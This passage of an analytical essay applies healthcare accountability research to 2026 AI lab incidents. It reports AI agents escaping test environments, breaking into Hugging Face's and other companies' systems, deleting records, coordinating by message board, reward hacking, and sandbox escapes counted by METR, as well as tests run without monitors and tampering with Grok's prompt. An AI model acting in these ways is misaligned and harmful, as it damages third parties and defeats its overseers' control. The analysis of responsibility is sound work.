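- It held reviews within 72 hours instead of five working days, and offered debriefings and counselling.
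- It removed judgmental language from many of its policies, and appointed volunteers to promote the approach at its sites.

The trust later began building the approach into how it hires and evaluates leaders, according to NHS England (2021).

### What happened to cases, reports and costs

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operating units | 66 | 37 |
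| Requests for face-to-face counselling, yearly average | 283 (2014 and 2015) | 378 (2016 and 2017) |
| Salary costs, yearly average after adjustments | £157 million | £148 million |

Reports of adverse events also rose by between 7% and 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. Kaur and colleagues assumed that the number of actual events stayed about the same, and took the increase as a sign of greater openness. They estimated that absence through illness was at first half a percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been, and a full point lower in 2017.

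The researchers put the economic benefit at about £2.5 million a year, or 1% of the trust's costs. They added £4 million a year in lower salary costs to £1 million in lower legal and termination costs, then assumed that half of the total was due to the new approach. The salary figure is puzzling because the two yearly averages differ by £9 million, and the researchers appear to have halved the gap without explaining why. Most of the drop occurred in 2016/17, when adjusted salary costs fell from £157 million to £143 million, before rising again to £154 million.

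### Why one trust cannot settle the cause

The fall in suspensions is the least surprising result, since the trust had decided to stop most of them. It shows that managers followed the new policy, but not whether care became safer. The fall in disciplinary cases has a similar weakness. In addition, the trust had acted because its numbers were unusually high, and such numbers often fall without any intervention.

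Some of the other improvements began before the trust had introduced most of the changes. Reports of adverse events were already increasing in 2014, and staff turnover had begun to fall by early 2015. Mersey Care was also taking part in a national programme to retain NHS staff and was acquiring other organisations. Without a similar trust for comparison, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

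Kaur and colleagues interviewed mostly executives and managers, and acknowledged that hearing directly from front-line staff would have been valuable. Two of the interviewees, the chief executive and the director of workforce, were also among the paper's five authors. Dekker was also an author. The researchers had played no part in running the programme, but several authors still had a stake in its success. They finished their evaluation right after the 18 months of changes, and said it was unclear whether the savings would last.

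Northumbria University has more recently reported larger falls at Mersey Care, of 85% in disciplinary investigations and 95% in suspensions, while the workforce more than doubled. The university published these figures to promote a course that it runs with Mersey Care, and, as with the earlier figures, the cause of the falls is uncertain. De Boer and Kaptein, one of whom co-wrote the 2019 study, still describe the evidence for economic benefits as "anecdotal".

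The study does show fairly well that Mersey Care, a large employer with some very high-risk patients, including people in secure hospitals, cut its disciplinary cases sharply without any sign in the published figures that reporting collapsed or costs soared. That should reassure a lab that wants to try something similar. To learn whether the approach works, the lab could introduce it in different teams at different times, as Mersey Care could have done across its more than 80 sites.

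### The families' objection

Clarkson, Haskell and colleagues (2019), in *Abandon the term “second victim”*, object to calling staff victims. Three of the four are mothers who lost a child after failures in medical care, and the fourth lost her father. They argue that victims bear no responsibility for what happened and have no duty to put it right, so a hospital whose staff call themselves victims implies, perhaps without meaning to, that the harm was bad luck that nobody could have prevented. They wrote that the actual victims are the patients, because "we arranged their funerals and buried them".

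They supported programmes that help staff, but complained that research and money had gone to staff while harmed patients and their families still received little of either.

Two groups replied in defence of the term "second victim". Lawton and colleagues at the University of Leeds and elsewhere accepted in *Supporting doctors who make mistakes* (2019) that the term may seem abhorrent to bereaved people, but said they had rarely met a health professional who did not punish themselves after harming a patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Why this patient safety advocate argues it's time to stop using “second victim”* quotes their view that obsessive checking, repeated tests and personal suffering justify the word until someone finds a better one. Gómez-Durán, Tolchinsky and colleagues, who run a support programme for doctors in Barcelona, wrote in *Neglecting the “second victim” will not help harmed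 patients or improve patient safety* (2019) that the term had drawn attention to a real problem and need not minimise what patients suffer.

These are good arguments for supporting staff, which Clarkson and colleagues had already accepted. They are a weaker defence of the word, since a hospital can offer the same help to "affected staff". They also do not explain why families receive so little.

Restorative practice should do better, because its first question covers everyone. But the Mersey Care study measured staff sickness, counselling, turnover and money. It included no results for patients or families, who had the most to lose, so nobody can tell from it whether they felt that the trust had repaired anything.

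### Whether repair lets people off

Repair may also let serious wrongdoing go unpunished. Suppose an engineer knows that a test can reach the internet, says nothing because of a deadline, and apologises movingly after the model attacks a hospital. If the hospital accepts the apology and the engineer returns to work, colleagues may conclude that apologising is easier than stopping a test. The people whom the next failure would hurt take no part in the meeting. A harmed company may also accept less than it deserves because it depends on the lab's products or wants to avoid a public fight.

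Defenders can reply that facing an injured person may be harder than receiving a written warning and the obligations can be demanding. Mersey Care also kept its disciplinary procedure alongside repair. It could still suspend someone who posed a threat, and 37 disciplinary cases went ahead in the later period.

This reply is convincing for honest mistakes and most shortcuts, but less so for someone who hides evidence or intends harm, because a restorative conversation depends on people telling the truth. The lab then needs the power to investigate, remove access and dismiss. It can still ask what the injured company needs, as the NHS now does before using its 2025 culpability test.

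When a lab runs both processes, an engineer will not speak freely to an injured company if her words may end up in a disciplinary file. The lab should tell her beforehand whether what she says can be used that way, and have someone not involved in the conversation gather the evidence for any disciplinary case. It cannot promise complete secrecy, since a court may be able to demand a record of the conversation.

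### What carries over to AI labs

All the studies of distress described here involve healthcare workers, so applying them to engineers and security responders requires some guesswork. The emotional shock may well be smaller for them. Scott and colleagues found that a personal connection made the shock worse, as for one interviewee whose patient was a child the same age as her daughter. An engineer whose model breaks into a distant company usually doesn't meet anyone who was harmed.

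Other pressures could be as bad or worse. Hospital errors rarely make international news, whereas OpenAI's staff could read strangers' opinions of the June 27 decision for months. Lab staff may also have few people to talk to, because an incident can involve trade secrets, security flaws and lawyers. Missouri's staff attributed similar isolation to privacy law. A lab could ease this isolation by naming a few colleagues with whom staff may discuss an incident, and getting its lawyers to agree in advance what staff can tell them.

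The timing would also differ. Medical staff usually learn of an emergency while they can still help the patient. Anthropic discovered its January incident about seven months later, when anyone who had worked on the test could no longer have intervened and might have remembered little of what they had done. An investigator who tells someone about an old mistake is delivering bad news, and should arrange support for that person before the interview.

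Missouri's survey is the easiest thing for a lab to copy. The lab could ask all technical staff whether a safety incident in the past year had caused them anxiety, depression or doubts about their ability to do the job, and whether they had received any support. An outside organisation should collect the answers, because in a team of five responders a manager could easily guess who wrote what. The lab would then learn whether it has a problem before building a programme to address it.

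### Whom the 2026 incidents hurt

The organisations that the models attacked come first, along with people whose data or accounts the models used. Some staff may also have been affected, although no public account describes how they felt. The needs in the last column are suggestions, since only the people affected can say what would help.

| Who | What happened | What they might need |
|---|---|---|
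| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents ran commands on its servers and took private code, data and credentials | A full account, help with security, perhaps compensation |
| Holders of four accounts on other services | The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and read from two more | Direct notice and a record of what the agents did |
| The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked, and its users | The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Restored records, proof that Anthropic has deleted any copies, notice to users |
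| Owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | The model used credentials from one of the systems | Notice and help in checking for further damage |
| Staff and contractors who missed early signs or set up the tests | They may face long investigations and public criticism | Someone safe to talk to, a fair hearing, a part in the repairs |
| OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring | Executives reportedly put speed first | An acknowledgement and a specific answer about what will change |

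Hugging Face is the only injured party whose requests are well known. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the hack that others could study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report in August gave much of the detail he requested, but left out most of what employees had decided and why.

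OpenAI had also added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work, and helped with Hugging Face's own review. OpenAI did not mention the computing power in its updates through July 29. Access to the models may be valuable, but it was the offer that suited OpenAI, and Hugging Face had already investigated the attack using open-source models of its own. A restorative process would start with what Hugging Face wanted and require OpenAI to explain any refusal.

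The relationship seems to have stayed friendly. On the day OpenAI admitted its role, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He was judging motive, more than a month before OpenAI explained what it had missed, and he was not speaking for anyone else whose data was involved. Hugging Face promised in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) to contact any affected partners and customers directly.

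People further from the centre of an incident can easily be forgotten. OpenAI said it would notify the owners of the other services, but individual account holders may not have heard anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had quietly updated its post to clarify that Modal, which hosts other firms' software, had not been hacked. The agents had got in through something that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured. A company wrongly associated with a breach is also harmed, and it needs a correction as prominent as the original statement.

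Mersey Care's practice of releasing facts early may be the most useful precedent for repairing harm inside the labs. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, the researchers warned that their colleagues had become afraid to speak up. OpenAI could not publish every confidential detail, but it could tell staff which kinds of contact with outside reviewers are allowed and let someone independent confirm that the researchers were not dismissed for allowed contact. If they were, reassuring staff would not be enough.

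The employees who reportedly warned executives about monitoring might also want more than an acknowledgement. They could reasonably think that whoever dismissed their warnings should lose authority over safety decisions. They can make that demand openly in a restorative meeting, but the meeting cannot force a powerful person to accept it.

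## Holding individuals to account

Some critics think blameless and restorative approaches have made safety work too forgiving. They believe people who knowingly ignore a good safety rule should be held personally accountable, even if their organisation has faults too.

### Unwashed hands

The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, both prominent in patient safety, argued for holding individuals to account in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. They still thought that most errors called for better systems rather than blame, but their main counterexample was hand-washing. In *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009), Wachter wrote that compliance at most hospitals was between 30% and 70%, despite years of campaigns and alcohol gel dispensers everywhere. He added that his own hospital would suspend him for not signing his discharge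 notes, but would do nothing if he chose not to clean his hands for the next five years.

Wachter contrasted this with aviation. The airline captain Chesley Sullenberger told him that if a pilot refused to complete a pre-flight checklist, the co-pilot would not take off and the airline would fire the pilot.

The proposed penalties were fairly mild. According to Infection Control Today's *Preventing medical errors*, staff who persistently failed to wash their hands would have to retrain and would lose a week's pay and the right to treat patients for that week. Surgeons who repeatedly skipped the "time-out", a pause to check that they have the right patient and the right body part, would lose two weeks. Warnings and counselling had to come first. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, listed the conditions that an employer should meet before punishing anyone:

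- The safety problem is important.
- There is strong evidence that the practice reduces harm.
- Staff have learned the practice and the evidence for it.
- The employer has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any side effects.
- Staff know which behaviour they will have to answer for.
- The employer checks compliance fairly and openly.

Wachter and Pronovost expected penalties for habitually ignoring safety rules to save lives, but they had no results to support this. Neither had found a hospital that imposed meaningful penalties.

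Wachter and Pronovost's argument conflicts with the substitution test. At a hospital where most doctors skip hand-washing, a doctor who also skips it should pass the test, because comparable colleagues do the same. Wachter and Pronovost would still punish that doctor, once the conditions were met, because they want to change the shared habit. Their approach can therefore address group-wide faults that the test misses. If OpenAI's staff had grown used to agents misusing the shared download service, a clear rule with a known penalty might have broken the habit. But the penalty has to start from an announced date and apply to everyone. Otherwise the lab would be punishing one engineer for something the whole team had recently been doing.

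Wachter wanted employers, not criminal courts, to impose these penalties. In *Should health care workers go to jail for medical errors?* (2009), he argued that a Wisconsin nurse who had bypassed some safety rules did not deserve jail. The later prosecutions of the American nurse RaDonda Vaught and the British doctor Hadiza Bawa-Garba therefore went well beyond what he proposed.

### What a wrongdoer owes

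Wachter and Pronovost called "no blame" a tool rather than a moral imperative, and they treated punishment as a tool too. By their argument, hospitals would have no reason to keep penalties that didn't make patients safer. The philosopher Reis-Dennis thinks this leaves out justice (*What 'Just Culture' doesn't understand about just punishment*, 2018).

Reis-Dennis starts from the idea that everyone in a hospital benefits from rules that also restrict them. Suppose a doctor supervising an operation leaves at a crucial moment to take a personal phone call. She has taken a freedom that her colleagues deny themselves, and treated them and the patient as if they mattered less than she does. If the patient is hurt, he has also lost something. A penalty that expresses blame makes everyone equal again. Docking her pay for the missed minutes would not be enough, because she would still have enjoyed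 an exemption that nobody else had. Reis-Dennis adds that blame respects the doctor herself, since it treats her as an adult who made a choice and not as a machine that needs adjusting.

He confines the argument to clear recklessness and malice, and allows excuses based on factors outside a person's control. But he also accepts that a penalty may be harsher when the act turns out badly, even if the outcome was partly luck. This makes outcome bias a principle, so two engineers who knowingly skipped the same check could receive very different punishments. A lab could avoid this by giving them the same penalty and asking the one whose test caused damage to do more to repair it.

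It is also unclear whether the people harmed want anyone punished. Hugging Face's chief executive made two requests of OpenAI, and neither was about what should happen to any employee. A company in that position may mainly want an explanation from the people who decided that the tests could continue, which OpenAI could give without disciplining anyone.

Patients may be less forgiving. *Responding to Clinicians Who Fail to Follow Patient Safety Practices* (Driver, Katz and colleagues, 2014), a survey that Wachter co-wrote, asked 183 patients, doctors, nurses and students in San Francisco how hospitals should respond when clinicians skip hand-washing, time-outs or checks of a patient's risk of falling. Everyone supported giving feedback. Patients and senior doctors were about equally likely to approve of fines, suspension or dismissal at some point, but patients generally wanted them after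 fewer lapses. Only 20 patients took part, and they were judging imagined lapses, so the result only hints at what injured people want.

### Responsibility under pressure

People who break safety rules often do so when they are tired, short of equipment or behind schedule. Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?*, looked at how much choice hospital staff have in such conditions. They interviewed 126 people and spent 664 hours observing work at five hospitals, three in England and two in unnamed African countries.

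Staff at every level tended to think it unfair to hold individuals to account for problems with outside causes. Staff often did not know the rules. The African hospitals had too few written protocols, while the English ones had so many, and changed them so often, that staff could not keep up. Shortages also limited what people could do. At one English hospital, a team that needed to put a breathing tube into a child had only one instrument, which was the wrong size.

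But the researchers also saw failures that shortages did not excuse. At one African hospital, twin babies died after a doctor missed a Sunday ward round and nobody acted on the signs of a worsening infection. The senior doctor who led the review said, "The system may have problems, but you must do your part."

A harder case concerned a junior doctor who left a very sick baby without fluids and antibiotics for several hours. He said the drugs were out of stock, but a senior colleague found them nearby within minutes. Drugs were often missing, and the junior doctor had come to assume that looking was pointless, but he could still have looked. Aveling and colleagues thought that in most cases, as in this one, circumstances narrow a person's choices without removing them. They added that staff who stop looking also teach newcomers not to look, so individuals help create the working conditions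 that later excuse them.

Aveling and colleagues concluded that never holding anyone to account risks making failure seem normal. They also found that harsh treatment did damage. Trainees at the African hospitals sometimes recorded events inaccurately because they feared humiliation and corrupt legal cases. The study is better evidence of how staff think about responsibility than of whether sanctions work, because the researchers began with a framework that already treated personal duty as essential and did not compare safety between hospitals that punished staff and those that did not.

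Other interviews suggest that staff accept responsibility more readily than punishment. Norwegian surgical teams in *The anatomy of safe surgical teams* saw themselves as a safety net for the patient. *Grounded accountability in life-and-death high-consequence healthcare settings* describes hospitals where accountability mostly meant reporting events, explaining them face to face and changing how people worked. A few cases led to sanctions.

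### xAI and Grok's instructions

The clearest example of an AI company blaming a person comes from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. In February 2025, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape all of its answers, telling it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved, that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should".

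According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which makes it harder to blame one person. If reviewers examined the change and let it through, the employee had followed at least part of the normal process and other people shared the mistake. Babuschkin said the employee had meant to help and that people make mistakes. Wachter's conditions would not justify a penalty, since nothing xAI published suggests that the employee had broken a clear rule or ignored a warning.

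Even so, Babuschkin had told millions of people where the employee used to work, which probably let colleagues guess who it was. Driver and colleagues found that respondents supported fines, suspension or dismissal more often than posting a clinician's lapses on a public website, so employers who think of public criticism as milder than a formal sanction may be mistaken.

In the second and worse case, someone changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies and said that whoever made it had "circumvented" the review process for prompts. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributed the phrase "rogue employee"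 to xAI, but the quotation in the story comes from a reply by Grok, which is an unreliable source. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* noted that xAI's statement strongly implied an insider was responsible but did not plainly say that an employee had made the change.

The Grok incident was a deployment failure rather than a containment failure, because the company released a faulty version of its product to the public but Grok did not reach any system it was meant to stay out of. This difference affects how far the case supports blaming individuals. Somebody deliberately edited Grok's instructions, and the unwanted answers followed directly, whereas OpenAI's agents took many steps that no employee had chosen when they broke into Hugging Face.

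xAI promised three fixes in May: it would publish Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The promise about review shows what had been wrong. Until then, one person could apparently change what Grok told the public without a second person's approval, three months after a similar embarrassment. If xAI's account is accurate, the person who bypassed the review did something seriously wrong. But somebody at xAI was also responsible for the review process, and had good reason after February to make sure that nobody could get round it.

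Critics doubted the explanation as well as the controls. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted long-standing questions about whether he or his lieutenants had interfered with Grok's answers. No published evidence shows that he ordered either change. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck told the Associated Press that the near-identical replies showed someone had hard-coded them, and she worried that the people in charge of a chatbot can easily manipulate what it presents as true. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) found that by April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and gave a vaguer answer, which the site took as a sign of deliberate adjustment. If the site was right, the February employee's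 aim was closer to the company's own than Babuschkin had implied.

xAI did not name the person behind the May change or explain how they had made it, and it did not answer when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone. It may have had good reasons to protect the person's privacy. But outsiders cannot tell whether anybody was held to account, or even whether the culprit was a junior employee or an executive. xAI had blamed an individual in public without giving the public any means of checking that the blame was fair.

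Grok failed again in July, posting replies with Nazi references. This time xAI traced the problem to a code update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Neither stricter review of prompts nor dismissing whoever was responsible in May would necessarily have prevented a fault in other code.

### Duties a lab could enforce

Some duties at an AI lab are about as clear as the duty to wash one's hands, but others depend so much on judgement that the people punished for breaching them would mostly be those who were unlucky.

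| Duty | Clear enough to enforce? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch off a monitor during a test without a second person's approval | Yes | It takes a deliberate act, which leaves a record |
| Never change a public chatbot's instructions without review | Yes | The same, although software can block the change altogether |
| Confirm before each run that the test environment is sealed | Yes, if the lab names who must do it | The check is quick and easy to audit |
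| Report any unplanned internet access | Yes | Staff need not judge how serious it is |
| Report every boundary breach | Only with a list of boundaries | Staff may disagree about whether agents that leave each other messages have crossed one |
| Pause after a severe alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes | Partly | The time limit is clear, but "severe" is a matter of judgement |
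| Notice that a model is becoming dangerous | No | It depends on expertise, and looks much easier in hindsight |

Whether anyone can be held responsible for breaching a duty can depend on how it is worded. A ban on disabling monitors would not have helped at OpenAI in July 2026, because the company had not been running its monitoring software on the tests involved. A better rule would forbid anyone to start a test until the monitor is on, and would make the person who approves the test responsible.

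There is also less evidence for these rules than for hand-washing. OpenAI says its monitoring software would have warned of the July attack, but the software Anthropic tried missed what Mythos 5 had done. A lab can reasonably require staff to keep a monitor running, but it shouldn't assume that this will prevent the next incident.

Auditing should be easier at an AI lab than in a hospital. Someone has to watch a doctor to know whether she washed her hands, whereas a lab's computers already record who changed a setting and when. Openness will be harder, because labs keep so much secret. For example, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's reasons for dismissing safety staff in October 2026.

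Wachter and Pronovost reserve penalties for persistent disregard, which suits duties that come up every day. An engineer who has skipped the connection check six times after two warnings is doing so deliberately. But a responder may see only one real boundary breach in a year, so a pattern would emerge far too late. For rare duties, a lab could stage breaches as drills and see who reports them. Responders who failed would get more training first, and would face a penalty only if they kept ignoring the rule.

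The public record does not show that anyone involved in the 2026 incidents meets all of Wachter's conditions for punishment, because the companies have not said which duties their staff had. A lab has no fair basis for punishing someone over a duty that it never wrote down or never told them they had.

### Who gets punished

Critics of personal accountability object that penalties tend to fall on junior staff. Wachter acknowledged that American hospitals had disciplined nurses for reckless behaviour while leaving doctors alone. Most doctors were self-employed and brought in patients and revenue, so a hospital that upset them could lose both. Aveling and colleagues also found managers reluctant to confront senior doctors, and staff who feared that challenging a superior would hurt their careers.

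AI labs have a similar problem, because a leading researcher can move to a competitor, and an executive who cuts a test short leaves fewer traces in the logs than the engineer who runs it. The people with most to fear from penalties seem to be aware of their risk. In the San Francisco survey, nurses, trainee doctors and students were all much less likely than patients to support penalties, while senior doctors were not.

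Supporters reply that senior people should be punished too. Wachter and Pronovost wanted the same penalties for physicians, nurses and technicians, and Aveling and colleagues warned against treating managers as part of "the system" when they also make choices. Wachter says that Jeannette Ives-Erickson, a nursing leader, would ask a nurse after a serious error whether she had done it on purpose. If the nurse said no, Ives-Erickson replied, "Well then it is my fault", because providing safe systems was her job.

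The story is admirable, but it depends on a boss who volunteers to take the blame. A lab would need firmer measures, such as letting staff report an executive's breach to someone outside that executive's control, and telling employees each year how many penalties went to each level of seniority. *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) describes a different remedy from the surgeon Atul Gawande, who wanted doctors to work like a racing driver's pit crew, with the whole team answerable for the result. That would spare the most junior member, but it could also let one careless person hide among careful colleagues.

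Junior staff also have to trust that managers will not use the rules against people who complain. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports one such claim. It is only an allegation, but a lab would have trouble persuading its staff that penalties were about safety if they believed it had done something similar.

### Rules that nobody can follow

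The other common objection is that the person who broke a rule often could not realistically have followed it. Aveling and colleagues saw many cases of this. A nurse cannot record every patient's observations hourly, as required, when half the shift is missing, and an engineer cannot run a two-hour check in the last hour before a deadline.

Wachter and Pronovost would allow penalties only after the employer had made the practice easy to follow. But the employer usually decides whether it has done so, and low compliance doesn't settle the question. If most engineers skip a check, it may be too slow, or they may have learned that nothing happens when they skip it. Wachter was confident that hand-washing had become a problem of the second kind, partly because he could see that gel dispensers were available.

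A lab could find out whether engineers have time to do a required check by having managers do it themselves, with the same tools and the same deadline. If the managers can't finish it either, the lab should change the rule or the schedule before it disciplines anyone. It could also let engineers delay a test when they have no time for the check, and record who overrules them. An engineer who then skips the check without asking for more time has a much weaker excuse, and if a manager orders the test to go ahead anyway, the lab will know whose decision it was.

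Keeping the list of punishable breaches short would help. The English hospital staff who could not keep up with their protocols would have had little chance of obeying them all. Wachter later argued for labelling only some practices "must do" and holding clinicians responsible for those, according to *The case for "must do" practices in healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review. A lab might start with the four duties that need the least judgement: keeping monitors on, getting changes reviewed, checking that tests are sealed and reporting unplanned internet access.

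## Holding the company and its leaders to account

Engineers can keep monitors on and check that tests are sealed, but they work to a timetable set by someone else. Executives decide how many tests a model needs before release, how many people will watch those tests and whether a strange result justifies a delay. Some critics therefore hold the executives and the company most responsible.

Two older theories are relevant to safety incidents at AI labs. Normalisation of deviance explains how a group comes to accept a danger it once took seriously, and the problem of many hands explains why nobody seems to be responsible afterwards.

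### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Vaughan concluded from years of archival research that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, but that their idea of an acceptable risk had changed. Many people had believed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to stay on schedule.

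Engineers had designed the joint assuming that gas would never damage the rings. In 1981 they found damage after the second shuttle flight. They investigated, calculated that the joint still had a safety margin, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When it happened again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each decision looked reasonable given the previous one, and each safe landing seemed to confirm it. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, but they were challenging a judgement their own group had approved for years, and their managers overruled them.

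Vaughan thought two conditions had kept this going. One was what she called a culture of production, in which people took tight budgets and schedules for granted. The other was structural secrecy, in which the division of work among teams and levels of management kept people from learning what others knew, even though nobody was hiding anything.

OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing a shared service in late May and again in June, and the company restarted its tests in July. Structural secrecy, in which teams do not know what other teams have seen, may describe this better than normalisation of deviance, in which a group grows used to a warning sign. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the agents had a message board. If so, they could not have grown used to it. The remedies also differ. Structural secrecy calls for a shared record of what each team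 has seen, while a team that has grown used to a danger needs an outsider to challenge its standards.

Normalisation may better describe how the whole industry treated cheating by models. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way, as an old problem, and gives the example of a decade-old program that collected points by driving a boat in circles. According to The Decoder, a review that METR published in May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from four leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier system cards, the safety documents it publishes about its models, had described milder forms of its models' faults. One model had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business, and another had used reckless methods to search for login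 details.

NASA's engineers had also documented the damaged rings. Recording a fault can make it seem under control, although publishing a system card gives outsiders a chance to object. To show that a lab had normalised this behaviour, an investigator would need evidence that its standards had slipped, such as a fault that delayed one model but not the next. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of cheating, which is some evidence that its standards had not slipped.

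### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the second theory in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the common solution of blaming whoever is at the top, because leaders often "take full responsibility" as a ritual that has no consequences for them, while everyone below them escapes scrutiny. He also rejected the common solution of blaming the whole organisation, because it makes it impossible to distinguish the person who pushed a bad decision through from the person who objected.

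Thompson wanted to judge each official separately. Officials are responsible if their acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, unless they acted under compulsion or out of ignorance that was not their fault. He did not accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse, which makes his approach stricter than the substitution test. He also thought that officials who only gave advice could be responsible. On this view, OpenAI's on-call staff could share responsibility for continuing the test on June 27 even if someone else had the final say. The person who accepted their advice and the executive who decided how much training they got could share it too.

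Mary Dixon-Woods and Peter Pronovost applied the idea to hospitals in *Patient safety and the problem of many hands* (2016), focusing on dangers that no single organisation can remove. A hospital can train nurses to use a confusing machine, but it cannot redesign one that the manufacturer sells to hundreds of other hospitals. If each hospital invents its own workaround, staff who move between them face new risks. They therefore wanted whole industries to solve such problems together.

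AI labs have the same difficulty with contractors. Irregular built test environments for several developers, so a fix at Anthropic alone would have left the others exposed. Anthropic has since written rules for its outside testers, and Irregular plans to publish its own proposals for the industry. If every lab writes different rules, a contractor's engineers could easily apply the wrong set.

Reorganisations inside a lab can divide responsibility among more people. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and gave its work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders of this work all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. That arrangement could work well if she has the authority to stop a test or a release,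 because the experts would work close to the engineers and one person would still be answerable. Without that authority, outsiders will find it harder to tell who made a bad decision.

### Evidence on time pressure

People at or near the labs have described pressure to work fast. That pressure could plausibly cause accidents, but it is hard to establish whether it caused these particular accidents.

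| | What people have said or admitted | How it could have contributed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff said the company put speed ahead of monitoring | Tests ran without the monitoring software | The reason the software was off |
| Irregular | Clients usually get results in 48 to 72 hours | Staff had little time to read transcripts | Any sign that a longer deadline would have led someone to check the connection |
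| Anthropic | It produced training environments faster than it could vet them | Faulty environments taught models to be reckless | A link between those environments and the models' behaviour in the incidents |

The evidence about OpenAI is mostly testimony. Staff told WIRED that pressure to ship products had crowded out safety work. The most direct evidence is that executives reportedly put release dates first when they replied to the two employees who had warned them about monitoring. But the reply came months before the breach, and OpenAI has not explained why the monitoring software was off in July. It may also have been off because of the cost of running it or a simple oversight.

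Irregular's deadlines probably affected how closely anyone read the results. It usually runs thousands of simulations or more for each release. The longest of the Anthropic runs that went wrong would have taken about half of a 72-hour turnaround and most of a 48-hour one, leaving little time for a person to read what the model had done. But someone could have checked the internet connection before the runs began, probably in minutes. Irregular has not said whether it chose the deadlines or its clients imposed them.

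Anthropic has published the most useful evidence, although some of it counts against the idea that haste was to blame. In August, it described the backlog that had led to its April freeze and suggested that its failure to remove every faulty environment was at least partly responsible for the incidents. It also trained a model on 80 such environments and showed that they can cause such behaviour in simulations. However, Anthropic's released models behaved much better in the same simulations, so their actual training had not had such an extreme effect.

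In September Anthropic looked for the source of one of the two faults it had identified, the models' habit of explaining away evidence that their targets were real. It found examples in training records, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward the habit. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but adding training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the problem. The case for blaming the pace of work is therefore weaker for this fault than Anthropic implied in its August post, but it remains plausible for the models' recklessness.

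In April, before the incidents, Anthropic also began reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. These changes suggest that its executives cared about more than speed. The company later acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Managers may have worried most about attackers breaking into Anthropic and too little about a model escaping from a test run by an outside firm.

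### The argument against "rogue agents"

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that talking about the models' behaviour protects the people who run the companies. They hold that a model has no intentions or knowledge of its own and that its outputs result from human decisions. In their view, investigators who start by asking why a model misbehaved accept the company's account of a strange new problem that nobody could have foreseen. They argue that investigators should first ask who set the model's goals, who loosened the safeguards and who decided to continue.

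Their report, for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, replaces "misalignment" with "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. They count 64 days of such failures at OpenAI, from the sighting on May 26 to July 29. The delays at the end of this period have attracted less attention than the breach, and they did not depend on a model doing anything clever. OpenAI confirmed on July 20 that its models were responsible, but it did not shut down the research models until July 23 or stop training and running them until July 25, and on July 29 it found one more copy still active.

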